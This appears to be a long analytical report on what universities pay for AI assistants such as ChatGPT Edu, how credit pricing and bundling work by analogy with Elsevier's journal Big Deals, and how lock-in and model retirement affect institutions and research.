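California State University, which has 22 campuses, paid $17 million for an 18-month contract ending in June 2026 and then agreed to pay $13 million a year for three years, according to Local News Matters. The first contract averaged $11.3 million a year, so the yearly cost rose by about 15%.

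However, the price per user may have fallen, depending on how many people the new contract covers. California State University's *CSU AI FAQ* lists 500,000 users under the old contract and a projected 675,000 under the new one, including graduates for up to a year after they leave. With those numbers, the yearly price per user fell 15%, from $22.67 to $19.26. But Cal State has only about 533,000 students and employees. Unless many graduates sign up or enrolment grows, the new contract costs about $24 a year for each person who can use it.

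The FAQ gives the price as $1.60 per user without naming a period, and only the arithmetic shows that it means per month. The FAQ puts the closest competing offer at $8 per user per month, which would come to about $65 million a year for 675,000 users.

The University of California (UC), a separate system of ten campuses in the same state, signed its own agreement with OpenAI in November. It pays $1.2 million for the year from 1 December 2026, according to the Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026), which cites the Los Angeles Times. *University of California Gives 300,000 Students Free ChatGPT and Codex* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the deal covers more than 300,000 students and 265,000 staff, which works out to about $2.10 per person. The staff figure may include people who work at UC's hospitals and clinics, which the deal leaves out, but UC would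 be paying $4 each even if the deal covered only the students.

The University of Colorado pays $2 million a year for 100,000 users, or $20 each, according to its *ChatGPT Edu soon to be available*. Its central office pays in the first year and the campuses pay after that. The agreement lasts three years but comes up for renewal every year. The provost said in CU Boulder's *Provost Ann Stevens answers questions on CU system-ChatGPT agreement* (2026) that the agreement did not commit the campus to further spending.

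| Buyer | Price per year | People covered | Per person per year | What the price includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cal State | $13m | 533,000 now, up to 675,000 | $19 to $24 | ChatGPT Edu; its FAQ lists no models or credits |
| Colorado | $2m | 100,000 | $20 | Basic functions |
| UC | $1.2m | About 565,000 | $2 | Basic models, and Codex with no monthly fee |

Cal State pays more than ten times as much as UC, though the two systems are about the same size and signed with the same company within a few months of each other. The gap is wider than any between the pairs of universities that bought Elsevier's package, but Cal State and UC may not have bought the same thing.

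UC's fee covers only basic models. Advanced models require credits, which UC buys at a 20% discount. OpenAI also waives the usual $10 a month per user for Codex, its coding assistant. The two deals are equally good if Cal State's price includes extra usage that would cost UC $11.8 million a year in credits. If it includes much less, Cal State is overpaying by comparison.

Extra features are a less likely explanation for the price difference between Colorado and UC. Colorado's $20 also pays for what the university calls "foundational functionality", and CU Boulder warns users that advanced or heavy use may cost more. CU Anschutz's *University OpenAI Initiative* mentions a separate paid version with more features. UC is more than five times as large, signed later and had bought from OpenAI since 2024, any of which could have helped it get a lower price. OpenAI may also expect to earn more from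 credits at a large research university, which would make cheap basic access a good way to attract customers.

### From flat prices to credits

Until mid-2026, staff at the University of Connecticut (UConn) could get a ChatGPT Edu seat with both basic and advanced models for a set price. According to UConn's *Upcoming Changes to ChatGPT Edu Subscriptions*, OpenAI told the university that from 1 July 2026 the set price would cover only basic models and a few advanced features. The more capable models, which OpenAI calls Thinking and Pro, would cost credits each time someone used them.

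UConn said this kind of billing would become the standard in the AI industry. When it announced the change, it was still working out how to budget for the credits and asking OpenAI how to see its own usage data.

A lower seat price can accompany the same change. UC Davis' *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New Terms* announced a cut from $240 to $144 a year for each seat. A seat now comes with unlimited use of basic models, three images and five long research reports a day, and 100 credits a week. Users spend the credits on advanced models, coding with Codex, or extra images and reports. The new seat is effectively 40% cheaper only for people whose past use fits within these limits. Someone who writes emails with a basic model saves $96 a year, but a programmer may use up the 100 credits early in the week.

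OpenAI's rate card sets how many credits each feature uses. If OpenAI raised those rates, the seat would still cost $144 but would cover less use.

Davis buys seats at $144 each, only for staff who ask for them and whose department will pay. At that price, UC's $1.2 million would buy about 8,300 seats, enough for 1.5% of the people its systemwide deal covers. The deal is good value if more than a small fraction of them use ChatGPT regularly and basic models are enough for them. Colorado's $2 million would buy about 13,900 seats, enough for 14% of its users, so a much larger share of them would need to use ChatGPT regularly to justify the expense.

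A two-part tariff combines a fixed fee with a charge for use. It lets a seller charge eager customers more without knowing in advance who they are. Publishers had to use a library's old print bills to guess what it would pay. When an AI provider sells credits, heavy users show how much they value the product by continuing to buy. The provider can also see which models each university uses and how often, possibly in more detail than the university can.

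A provider may use credits to match prices to computing costs rather than to extract more money. A long piece of reasoning by an advanced model uses far more computing power than a short reply from a basic one, and under a flat price, light users help pay for heavy ones.

Either way, the base fee may be the smaller part of the bill. If one in fifty of the people covered at UC, or 11,300 users, each spent $10 a month on credits, the credits would cost about $1.36 million a year, which is more than the base fee.

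### What has happened to token prices

Seat prices are easier to judge when compared with the price of the tokens a user consumes. Token prices have followed different trends depending on whether the buyer wants a fixed level of ability or the best model available.

The price of a fixed level of AI ability has dropped quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the price of reaching a given test score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test (*LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, 2025). OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023. By July 2024 it charged 15 cents for the same number of tokens on GPT-4o mini, a small model that did many of the same jobs.

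Prices for the top models have moved up and down. Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and the same for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, then cut the price to $5 with Opus 4.5 that November. OpenAI raised its price in late 2025, from $1.25 for GPT-5 to $1.75 for GPT-5.2. A buyer who always wants the newest model accepts whatever price comes with it. Advanced models also tend to write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for those tokens too, so a task can cost more even when the price per token falls.

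A rough calculation shows how much the choice of model affects the cost of a seat. Suppose a light user makes 100 requests a month, each with 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. With GPT-4o mini, at 60 cents per million output tokens, a year of this use would have cost about 54 cents, including input. With Opus 4.5, at $25 per million output tokens, it would have cost $21. These are list prices for older models, and real conversations often use more input because the model rereads earlier messages. Still, the difference between $2 and $20 a head is about what one would expect if one contract covered small models and the other covered top ones, although Colorado pays $20 for basic functions.

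### Whether today's prices will last

AI providers may be selling cheaply to win customers and may raise prices once universities depend on them. Competition may instead keep prices low. The US government's contracts offer some evidence for both possibilities.

In August 2025, OpenAI began offering ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 a year. Anthropic offered similar terms, Google and xAI charged less than 50 cents, and Microsoft offered its Copilot assistant free for a year, according to *오픈AI, 美 정부기관에 AI 모델 50% 할인 공급키로*, a Korean news report (Jeong, 2026). OpenAI ended its $1 offer in the autumn of 2026, when more than a million public employees were using ChatGPT. From October, agencies pay half the commercial price for what they use. An agency whose use would cost $100,000 at list price now pays $50,000 instead of a token sum.

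*GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* (Robles, 2026) noted that the government's deals with Anthropic and Google were also about to expire. In this case, an introductory price lasted about a year and was followed by a very large increase.

Competition has since kept a substantial discount in place, but it hasn't brought back the $1 price. OpenAI waived its licence fee, normally $15 per user per month, and extended the new offer to state, local and tribal governments (OpenAI, *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, 2026). California had already agreed a half-price deal for Claude with Anthropic that summer. In December OpenAI offered the state's agencies the same discount, with no licence fee and no minimum purchase (Constantin, *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California*, 2026).

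Providers' accounts, which people often cite as a sign that prices must rise, can show large losses that have little to do with what customers pay. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and a net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Most of that loss was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The operating loss, the amount by which the cost of running the business exceeded revenue, was $567 million, or 3.3% of revenue. Prices about 3% higher would have covered it if customers had used just as much, and Anthropic had made an operating profit the quarter before.

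The accounts give more reason for concern about costs. Anthropic blamed the operating loss mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. It also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, equal to roughly 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It can meet those commitments only if revenue keeps growing fast. New customers and heavier use could supply that growth, but if sales slow, raising prices is an obvious alternative. The figures cover the whole company, so they don't show whether it makes or loses money on universities.

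The publishing record suggests that a company's profits or losses are a limited guide to whether it will raise prices. Elsevier kept raising its prices while it was highly profitable, because libraries had no alternative. A profitable AI provider could do the same if its customers found it hard to leave, while one that loses money may be unable to raise prices if a rival is just as good.

The most likely outcome for universities is that basic access stays cheap while spending on frontier models grows. Many companies can supply a basic assistant, and running one has become cheaper, but few can supply a frontier model. Researchers who build their work around a frontier model will find it hardest to switch providers. This forecast rests on about two years of university contracts, and a shortage of computing power could raise the price of both kinds of access.

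How long a contract should run depends partly on what the university is buying. A university may regret fixing the price of basic access for three years if the market price falls in the meantime. Cal State committed to $39 million over three years, and a few months into that period UC bought at least basic access for a small fraction of the price. UC's price is guaranteed for only one year, although the general agreement it signed with OpenAI in 2024 has a three-year term and two optional extensions, according to the UC procurement office's *OpenAI* page. A multi-year price guarantee is worth more for credits and advanced models, where the bill is more likely to grow.

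### Figures to ask for

The federal agreement with OpenAI shows what a large buyer can obtain. According to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), which summarises the government's documents, OpenAI must supply data on usage and savings, and the parties will review progress after one year. The agreement also includes "most-favored pricing protections", which usually entitle a buyer to any better price the seller gives a comparable customer. Such protections can make the seller less willing to discount for others, so they may benefit the first buyer more than later ones.

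A smaller institution may not get all of these terms, but it can ask for the following figures before it signs:

- **The yearly cost per active user.** The total should include the base fee and expected credits. The university should divide it by the number of people who used the service in the past month, because the number entitled to use it makes almost any offer look cheap.
- **The rate card.** The university needs to know how many credits a typical task uses on each model, what an extra credit costs, and whether the provider can change these rates during the contract.
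- **Usage by model and type of user.** Averages can hide a few laboratories that account for most of the credits. A trial of two or three months in several departments would give a new buyer a first estimate.
- **The cost of the same usage elsewhere.** The university can multiply its token counts by the provider's list prices, by a rival's, and by what a host charges for an open-weight model. If the seat price is higher than all three, the provider should be able to explain what else it pays for.
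- **The price at renewal.** A discount of 50% offers no protection if the provider doubles its list price. A maximum price in dollars, or a cap on the yearly increase, does.
- **What similar institutions pay, and for what.** Lawson and Meghreblian left out the second part and could not be sure their universities had bought the same package. A request for another university's AI contract should cover the order form, the rate card and the amount spent on credits.

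## Judging a bundle

A price is harder to judge when it covers several products. Publishers sell thousands of journals in one contract, and software companies now add AI assistants to the office programs that universities already rent. A university may save money on such a package, or it may pay for things it would never have bought separately.

### Why sellers bundle

Suppose a publisher has two journals and two customers. Library A would pay up to 100 for the first journal and 40 for the second. Library B would pay up to 40 for the first and 100 for the second. If the publisher charges 100 for each journal, each library buys only its favourite and the publisher earns 200. If it charges 40 for each, both libraries buy both journals, but the publisher earns only 160. If it sells the journals only as a package for 140, both libraries buy it and the publisher earns 280.

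Readers at both libraries now have both journals, but in money terms the libraries are no better off than when they bought one journal each. Each pays 40 more for a second journal it values at 40, so the publisher keeps the whole gain.

The package sells because the libraries value each journal differently but the pair equally. With thousands of journals, high and low valuations tend to average out, so a publisher can predict what a library will pay for the whole list more easily than what it will pay for one title. *Bundling and competition on the Internet* (Bakos and Brynjolfsson, 2000) showed that large bundles of digital goods can be profitable for this reason if an extra copy costs very little to produce.

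Suppose that each journal costs the publisher 60 for every library it serves. Single sales bring in 200 and cost 120, for a profit of 80. The bundle brings in 280 and costs 240, for a profit of 40. The publisher is spending 60 to supply each library with a second journal that the library values at 40. With these numbers, bundling is more profitable than single sales only if the cost is below 40. Online journals easily meet that condition, but AI may not, because every answer uses computing power.

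However, the cost of AI depends on how much people use it, and people who value a product little may also use it little. If each library's less valued product costs only 10 to serve, the bundle earns 280 − 120 − 20 = 140, compared with 80 from single sales. A flat-price AI bundle can therefore be profitable as long as heavy users don't run up large costs. Credits for advanced models limit that risk, so AI bundles will probably allow plenty of use of features that are cheap to run and restrict use of expensive ones.

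### The terms of a Big Deal

*Exclusion or Efficient Pricing?* (Edlin and Rubinfeld, 2004) describes the terms Elsevier offered libraries in New England in November 2002. The table shows the basic price for a library that spent $100,000 a year on Elsevier's printed journals and wanted online access to all of them.

| Plan | What the library received | Commitment | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Collection | Print and online | None beyond one year | $125,000 |
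| Complete Collection | Print and online | Keep up its spending | $112,500 |
| E-Choice | Online, with print at a quarter of the list price | Keep up its spending | $90,000 |

A library that promised to maintain its spending paid half as much extra for online access as one that made no such promise. The Complete Collection also capped price increases at 7.5% a year, a rate that would double a bill in less than ten years, while the Limited Collection had no cap.

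The commitment usually lasted two to five years. During that time, a library that dropped a journal could spend the money on another Elsevier title but got little or none of it back. At renewal, Elsevier again started from the library's old spending, unless the library returned to buying titles one by one. In 2002, a librarian in Hong Kong complained that Elsevier's minimum price for a new contract was the cost, at 2003 prices, of the journals her library had held in 1997.

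Libraries could also pay a further fee to get journals they had never bought. The fee for a whole subject was 15% of the print price of the missing titles. Edlin and Rubinfeld gave the example of a college that bought $10,000 worth of Elsevier's mathematics journals when the full set cost $100,000. The college would pay $23,500 for the full set, while a university that already bought $90,000 worth would pay $91,500.

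### How a bundle squeezes other purchases

A contract with fixed yearly increases can gradually use up a budget. Suppose a library spends 70 of its budget of 100 on one bundle, and the bundle's price rises by 5% a year while the budget rises by 2%.

| Year | Budget | Bundle | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| 1 | 102 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
| 3 | 106.1 | 81.0 | 25.1 |
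| 5 | 110.4 | 89.3 | 21.1 |
| 10 | 121.9 | 114.0 | 7.9 |

After five years, the library has about 21 left, down from 30, even though its budget has grown every year. If the prices of its other purchases also rise by 2% a year, that 21 buys only what 19 bought at the start. Soon after the twelfth year, the bundle costs more than the whole budget.

The library is also more exposed to budget cuts. If the university cuts the budget by 5% in the fifth year, the library loses 5.5 but still owes the full price of the bundle. Its other spending then has to fall by 26%.

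Research libraries shifted their spending from books to journals. Shu, Mongeon and colleagues (2018), in *Is It Such a Big Deal?*, followed 34 North American university libraries from 1986 to 2011. The share of their materials budgets that went to journals and other serials rose from 53% to 73%, and spending on books fell by 21% after adjusting for inflation. Bundles cannot explain the whole shift, because journal prices were rising quickly well before publishers introduced the Big Deal.

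Growing AI use could squeeze a computing budget in the same way, even at constant prices.

### How bundles affect smaller publishers

A small publisher can lose a sale to a bundle even if its journal is much cheaper. Edlin and Rubinfeld give the example of Elsevier's *Journal of Economic Theory*, which cost $2,070 in 2002. Under some Big Deals, a library that cancelled a title saved only a tenth of its list price, here $207. If a rival offered an equally good journal for $300, a library that switched would have paid $93 more in total, although the new journal's price was a seventh of the old one's. To win the sale on price, the rival would have needed to charge less than $207 or persuade the library to give up Elsevier's whole package.

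Edlin and Rubinfeld concluded that Big Deals might violate American competition law, but did not decide whether the harm outweighed the benefit of wider access. Their evidence that bundles kept new publishers out came mainly from librarians, who said they would spend more on small publishers if cancelling a title saved its full price. Edlin had co-founded Berkeley Electronic Press, which competed with the large publishers.

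*Bundling Electronic Journals and Competition among Publishers* (Jeon and Menicucci, 2006) presents a mathematical model of a library that divides a fixed budget between journals and books. In the model, each additional dollar the library spends on books benefits it slightly less than the one before. Publishers know how much the library values each journal, and an extra copy costs them nothing.

A small example shows how bundling raises prices in this model. A publisher sells two journals at 10 each, and the library values each at 15. If the library dropped one, it could spend the 10 on the books it most wants, which are also worth 15 to it. The publisher therefore cannot raise the price of either journal without losing the sale. If the library dropped both, the second 10 would buy less important books, worth perhaps 12. When the publisher sells the journals only as a pair, the library has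 to choose between journals worth 30 and books worth 27, so the publisher can charge somewhat more than 20 and still sell the pair.

The larger the bundle, the more a publisher gains in this way. Jeon and Menicucci found that every publisher in the model profits from bundling its own journals, but each bundle leaves less money for other publishers. Small publishers have to lower their prices and may sell nothing. The library buys fewer books and possibly fewer journals.

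In the earlier example with two libraries, bundling gave readers more journals. The results differ because that publisher charged both libraries the same price for a single journal, which was too high for one of them. In Jeon and Menicucci's model, publishers can set a separate price for each library, so they don't need a bundle to reach those that would pay less. Before the Big Deal, publishers mostly sold journals at one list price, so the first bundles probably widened access. The model fits later contracts better, because by then publishers were negotiating prices with each library.

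The model also predicts that, when publishers bundle, the largest one will offer the most for any journal that comes up for sale. Without bundling, all publishers would offer the same amount. The waves of journal sales that began in 1997 fit this prediction but do not confirm it. The first wave came before Big Deals were common, and many small societies sold because of the cost of going online.

Some newcomers got around the barrier by charging authors instead of libraries, so they could grow even when Big Deals had used up library budgets. Larivière and colleagues found that the five largest publishers' share of biomedical papers fell from 49% in 2009 to 42% in 2013, mainly because of new publishers such as PLOS.

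### How much of a bundle readers use

Shu and colleagues compared what libraries bought to what researchers at their universities cited. The figures below are medians for the 34 libraries, in 1986 dollars.

| | 1986 | In between | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journals per library | 15,617 | 13,682 (2001) | 68,837 |
| Cost per journal subscribed to | $90 | $198 (2000) | $64 |
| Cost per journal cited | $280 | $439 (2005) | $363 |

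The number of subscriptions more than quadrupled, but the number of journals that researchers cited only doubled. The average subscription therefore became cheaper, while the cost per cited journal ended 30% higher than in 1986.

It isn't clear that bundles caused that 30% increase. The cost per cited journal was already rising in the 1990s, and it fell by 17% between 2005 and 2011, when Big Deals were widespread. Citations also miss much of what a library is for. If students read a journal every week but no researcher at the university cited it, the study counted it as unused.

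But download data show a similar concentration. Shu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which fewer than 30% of the journals in Big Deals accounted for 80% of the articles readers opened. Library Journal reported that the less-cited half of Elsevier's Freedom Collection drew only 5% of the collection's citations. If a library paid $1 million for the 2,200 titles and split the price in proportion to citations, titles in the top half would average about $860 each and those in the bottom half about $45. The number of titles in a package is therefore a poor guide to its value.

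A journal with few citations worldwide may still be essential to one department of a university. Ivy Anderson of the California Digital Library, which buys online subscriptions for the University of California, told Library Journal that the university's range of programmes gave it a reason to take even niche titles.

Supporters of the Big Deal mostly defend it because it widens access. Anderson explained in Information Today's *The Big Deal Not Price But Cost* that when one member of a consortium subscribes to a journal, all the members may get access to it. Authors and editors also welcomed the larger readership. In Edlin and Rubinfeld's example, a college got mathematics journals with a list price of $90,000 for an extra $13,500.

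This defence is strongest in the first year of a contract, when a library gains many new titles at once. In later years, the price keeps rising and the library can save little by giving up titles it doesn't need.

### AI assistants in office software

Microsoft 365 is a subscription to Word, Excel and related programs. Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to the home versions in Australia in October 2024 and worldwide in January 2025, and raised the price. In Australia, the Personal plan went from A$109 to A$159 a year and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179.

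In October 2025, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft. The ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* alleges that Microsoft told roughly 2.7 million subscribers to accept Copilot at a higher price or cancel. Microsoft also offered a "Classic" plan, with the old features at the old price, but subscribers saw it only after they had started to cancel. The ACCC argued that many would have chosen it if they had known about it. The price difference between the plans showed exactly what the AI features cost, A$50 a year for Personal and A$40 for Family, but most subscribers had no chance to decide whether the features were worth it.

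Italy's competition authority began investigating the price rise in June 2026, according to Clubic's *Microsoft sous enquête en Italie pour avoir augmenté le prix* (2026). Britain's Competition and Markets Authority followed in July, according to Stanciuc's *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (2026). The Australian and British cases concern plans for individuals and families, so they are not evidence that Microsoft misled universities.

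A separate British investigation does cover organisations. In October 2026, the CMA proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, which would let the CMA impose special rules on the company. *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software* (Salvador, 2026) reported that these rules might cover bundles, compatibility between products and customer choice. *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* (Ingham, 2026) reported that the CMA is also looking at how rivals to Copilot are affected. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final decision. A British university that signs a long contract before then could ask for the right to renegotiate if the rules change.

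Google made a similar change to its office software for businesses in January 2025. Its Gemini assistant had been an optional extra at $20 per user per month. Google included it in the Business Standard plan and raised the plan's price from $12 to $14. For an organisation with 1,000 users, 50 of whom had Gemini, the monthly cost of the assistant rose from $1,000 to $2,000. If 500 had Gemini, the cost fell from $10,000 to $2,000. The new arrangement is cheaper for any organisation that would have bought the assistant for more than one user in ten.

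A bundled assistant can also make it harder for a rival to win customers. Suppose an assistant adds $25 per person to the price of an office package and the university cannot remove it. A rival that costs $40 per person must be worth $40 more to the university than the bundled assistant. If the university could drop the bundled assistant and save $25, the rival would need to be worth only $15 more. The calculation is the same as for the economics journal, but the effect could be stronger in AI because two assistants, unlike two journals, can often do the same work. This is an inference from journal contracts, and it doesn't show how many universities have turned down a better assistant for this reason.

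### AI tools in journal packages

Publishers also sell AI tools to their library customers. In 2024, for example, Elsevier launched Scopus AI, which answers questions using the abstracts in its Scopus database. If a publisher includes such a tool in a journal package, the library may find it hard to tell how much of the next price increase pays for journals and how much for AI.

Licence terms can make such a tool difficult to replace. According to BCcampus' *The Role of the Academic Library* (2025), a chapter of a Canadian open textbook, many standard contracts forbid libraries to analyse the text of journal collections by computer or use it to train AI. Some libraries are renegotiating these terms, and others are buying special collections that allow such use, at extra cost.

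A university might prefer a general AI model for searching and comparing thousands of articles, but its journal licence may not allow that. The publisher can give its own tool the full text of its journals without anyone's permission. That tool could therefore have some of the journals' market power, even if other models are just as capable. A library should ask for the right to use other AI tools on the journals it pays for, priced separately from the publisher's own assistant.

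### Pricing the parts separately

The simplest way for a university to find the price of an AI assistant is to ask for one offer with it and one without. If the seller describes the assistant as free, the university can ask for a discount for leaving it out. If the seller refuses, the university can roughly estimate the price without the assistant by taking what the package cost before the assistant was added and adjusting for normal yearly increases.

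The university can then compare this cost with the cost of buying the assistant only for people who need it. Suppose a university has 10,000 staff, and its office software rises from $100 to $125 per person per year when the seller adds an assistant. The increase totals $250,000 a year. If a trial suggests that 1,500 people would use the assistant regularly, that is $167 for each of them. At the $144 a year that UC Davis charges for a ChatGPT Edu seat, separate seats for them would cost $216,000. If the two assistants are equally good, the bundle is cheaper only when more than about 1,740 people would use it.

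For journals, the library can start with its own download records. It adds up the individual subscription prices of the titles it would certainly keep, then estimates the cost of buying single articles from the rest. In 2002, Elsevier charged libraries with the Complete Collection $22 per article from journals they did not subscribe to. Suppose the publisher's package costs $500,000, the essential titles cost $420,000 individually, and readers need 2,000 articles a year from the other journals. At $22 each, those articles would cost $44,000, so the library could cover the same needs for $464,000 without the package.

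Comparing a bundle's price with the price of the few titles a library needs is more useful than looking at the advertised discount, because the publisher also sets the list prices. A bundle at 80% off the combined list price may still cost more than those few titles. The comparison should also cover every year of the contract, because a bundle that is cheaper in the first year may not be by the fifth.

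Before signing, the university should ask how much it would save if it later dropped each part. A seller may value an assistant at $25 per person but take only $5 per person off the bill if the university gives it up. The university should then compare the price of any replacement with the $5 it would save.

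## Finding what ties the institution to a provider, and covering it in the contract

A university that knows the price of each part of a bundle can work out what it would save by dropping one. It also needs to know how much staff time the change would take, which price lists don't include. Publishers, for example, have sold universities research software alongside journals for about twenty years, and universities have arranged some of their own administration around it.

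### The publishers' second business

According to MarketBeat's *Relx Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*, databases, software tools and electronic reference works brought in about 40% of the revenue of Elsevier's division in 2025, or roughly £1.1 billion. Research publishing brought in a little over half. *Surveillance Publishing* (Pooley, 2022) listed Elsevier products for nearly every stage of research, from laboratory records (Hivebench) to online mentions of finished papers (Plum Analytics). Other publishers also expanded into software and data. Wiley bought Atypon, whose software runs journal websites and reports on what readers do there. Springer Nature's main owner, Holtzbrinck, also owns Digital Science, which sells the Dimensions database.

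Elsevier's products show how separate purchases can grow into one system. Elsevier launched Scopus, a database of abstracts and citations, in 2004. For each article in the journals it covers, Scopus records who wrote it, where they work and which papers they cited. SciVal followed in 2008 or 2009. It uses those records to make comparisons, so a university can see whether other researchers cite its chemists more often than a rival's.

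Pure is software that universities use to track their own research. Elsevier acquired it in August 2012 by buying Atira, a Danish company. Elsevier explained in *Elsevier Acquires Atira, a Provider of Research Management Solutions* (2012) that Pure combines records from a university's personnel, finance and grant systems with outside data such as Scopus. Two years later, Elsevier linked Pure to SciVal. Research managers could then select articles in Pure, analyse them in SciVal and see some of SciVal's measures in Pure, according to *Elsevier Enhances Pure, Providing New Research Analysis Functionalities* (2014).

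Universities then use the results to make decisions. *The Platformisation of Scholarly Information and how to Fight It* (Ma, 2023) gives the example of the University of Liverpool, which told 47 researchers in January 2021 that their jobs were at risk. Its criteria included grant income and a Scopus measure called field-weighted citation impact, which compares a paper's citations with the average for similar papers.

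A university that wants to replace Pure can probably export its records, since Elsevier advertises Pure as "interoperable and open" in *Empowering academic excellence with data integration*. But its staff would still have to reconnect the personnel, finance and grant systems, check that old reports come out the same, and learn the new program. If the university dropped Scopus as well, its citation figures would change, because another database covers different journals. It might then have to reset targets that departments had worked towards for years.

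Unlike a library that needs a particular journal, a university can replace Pure, but it has to redo much of its own work. If AI follows this pattern, universities will depend more on what their staff have built around a model than on the model itself.

### Whether universities are buying back their own data

Pooley calls this business "surveillance publishing". He objects that universities pay for subscriptions and publishing fees, then pay again for products made from their own researchers' articles, citations and reading habits. He thinks journal profits probably financed Elsevier's purchases of software companies. He also expects scores from these products to influence hiring and funding, where they may make existing biases look objective. A 2020 contract between Elsevier and Dutch universities drew protests largely because it included such products along with the journals.

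Sarah Lamdan, a law professor who wrote *Data Cartels*, made a related argument in *Interview Sarah Lamdan*, published by the Canadian Association of University Teachers. She said academics who use these products are "data providers" as well as customers. She was particularly worried about Interfolio, which holds records from hiring and tenure decisions, and wanted RELX to keep those records separate from the other personal data it holds.

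The companies' main defence is that the tools save work. In the Atira announcement, Elsevier said Pure helped universities win grants, keep strong researchers and submit data to Britain's national research assessment. *Market Dynamics, Governance and Open Research Metadata in the AI Era* (Hook, 2026) explains why such data costs money to produce. One author writes "University of Oxford", another "Oxford University" and a third only a department's name. Researchers also move and journals change publishers, so somebody has to keep correcting the records.

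Hook works for Digital Science, so he has an interest in the argument. But he accepted that Web of Science and Scopus had for years kept more data behind a paywall than their costs justified, because it was hard for rivals to enter the market and for universities to leave. He pointed out that newer databases now produce much of the same data more cheaply.

The privacy dispute is harder to settle. *Navigating Risk in Vendor Data Privacy Practices*, a report on Elsevier's journal website ScienceDirect, warns that personal data from academic products could end up in the surveillance products of LexisNexis, another RELX business. Elsevier denies selling personal usage data to anyone. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company says it collects readers' IP addresses for security and to produce the usage reports it owes libraries. It keeps the addresses for up to thirteen months, and sometimes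 longer.

Universities buy analyses of their own publications, and Hook's account suggests that they paid too much while they had few alternatives. This commercial complaint does not depend on any hidden transfer of data. Even if Pure saves a university more than it costs, the publisher may overcharge at renewal if it knows that replacing Pure would take a year.

### What ties a university to an AI provider

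In *Universities Need AI Infrastructure. They Don't Need AI Lock-In*, Smith (2026) predicted that universities would become dependent on AI providers in the same way, as staff develop routines around an assistant, build their own versions of it, connect it to other systems and eventually let it act in them. Smith gave no measurements, so the article can't show how hard it would be to leave. Looking at what staff would have to move gives a rough idea.

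Stored conversations are mostly text, and few matter a month later. The exceptions record how someone analysed data or reached a decision, and staff should save those elsewhere anyway.

A custom assistant usually consists of written instructions and some reference files. Copying them takes minutes, but a different model may follow the same instructions differently. Most of the work of switching is testing, especially if students rely on the answers.

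Connections to internal files take more work, because someone has to make sure the assistant shows each person only what that person may see. An institution that switches providers has to set up these permissions again and often needs a new security review, however good the new model is.

The closest parallel to Pure is an agent, a program that uses a model to carry out a series of steps on its own. An agent might read incoming forms, look up records and file the results, so it depends on several systems. Its developers have also adjusted it to one model's typical mistakes, and another model will make different ones.

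Changing one staff member's habits takes little effort, but a university may have ten thousand people to retrain. Course materials are moderately hard to change. Lecturers have to replace screenshots and exercises, though many of these would need updating anyway when the provider redesigns its product.

An AI provider should be easier to leave than Pure in one respect, because a rival's model can help rewrite the connecting software and compare the old agent's output with the new one's. Some of the work of switching may therefore become easier as models improve, but programmers can do it this way only if they have access to the old agent's instructions and past results.

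Smith recommends that a university run its own layer of software for logins, permissions and security, with models from several companies underneath. UNSW Sydney, which is giving ChatGPT Edu to more than 80,000 students and staff, says it is also developing an environment with several models. A university that takes this approach has to maintain the layer itself and may get new features later than customers who use the provider's own product. The approach makes most sense for connections and agents, since they cost the most to rebuild.

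### When the provider withdraws a model

Developers also retire models while contracts are still running. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) measured how far this affects published research in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*. They took 74,029 papers published between 2018 and June 2026 from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on computer processing of language. They used a language model to list every model used in each paper, then matched the closed models to their developers' official retirement dates. When they checked 100 papers by hand, the list was about 95% accurate.

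Of these papers, 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, including nearly half of the papers published since 2023. OpenAI's models appeared in 95% of the 20,575, Google's in 23% and Anthropic's in 16%. The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers used several companies' models, so the 95% does not show how many relied on OpenAI alone. More than half of the papers published since 2023 also used an open-weight model.

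| Papers that used a closed model from the three companies | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one model marked for retirement or already retired | 14,723 | 71.6% |
| At least one model already shut down | 7,067 | 34.3% |
| Every such closed model already shut down | 1,348 | 6.6% |

About half of the papers in the first row used models that still worked in June 2026, so their authors had some time left to repeat the experiments. Dong and colleagues regard their figures as minimums, since they could not date 28% of the mentions of closed models. Only 14% of mentions gave an exact version, and where a paper said only "GPT-4", the researchers assumed that the whole family retired together, which could make the figures too high. Researchers who study language models use them far more than most academics do, so the shares would be lower in other fields.

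Retiring a model does the most damage to research about the model itself. Suppose a team finds that a model gives lower marks to essays by non-native speakers. Three years later, another team runs the same essays through the model's successor and finds no difference. The first team may have made a mistake, or the developer may have fixed the problem, and nobody can rerun the old model to find out. If the first team had only used the model to sort survey answers by topic, others could check the result by sorting a sample by hand.

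Dong and colleagues want authors to report the exact model version they used, the service they used to access it, its retirement status and what it cost. They also want authors to plan for when the model is no longer available. Authors can publish the model's raw answers so that others can check the analysis, or repeat the experiment on a named open-weight model. A university could require this of its own researchers without the provider's consent.

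Libraries are often better protected when they lose a journal. Many contracts give a library permanent access to the years it paid for, either on the publisher's website or through an independent archive, so a historian can usually reread an article from 2012 after the library cancels the journal. This access does not cover later issues, and in a Big Deal it may leave out journals the library never subscribed to individually.

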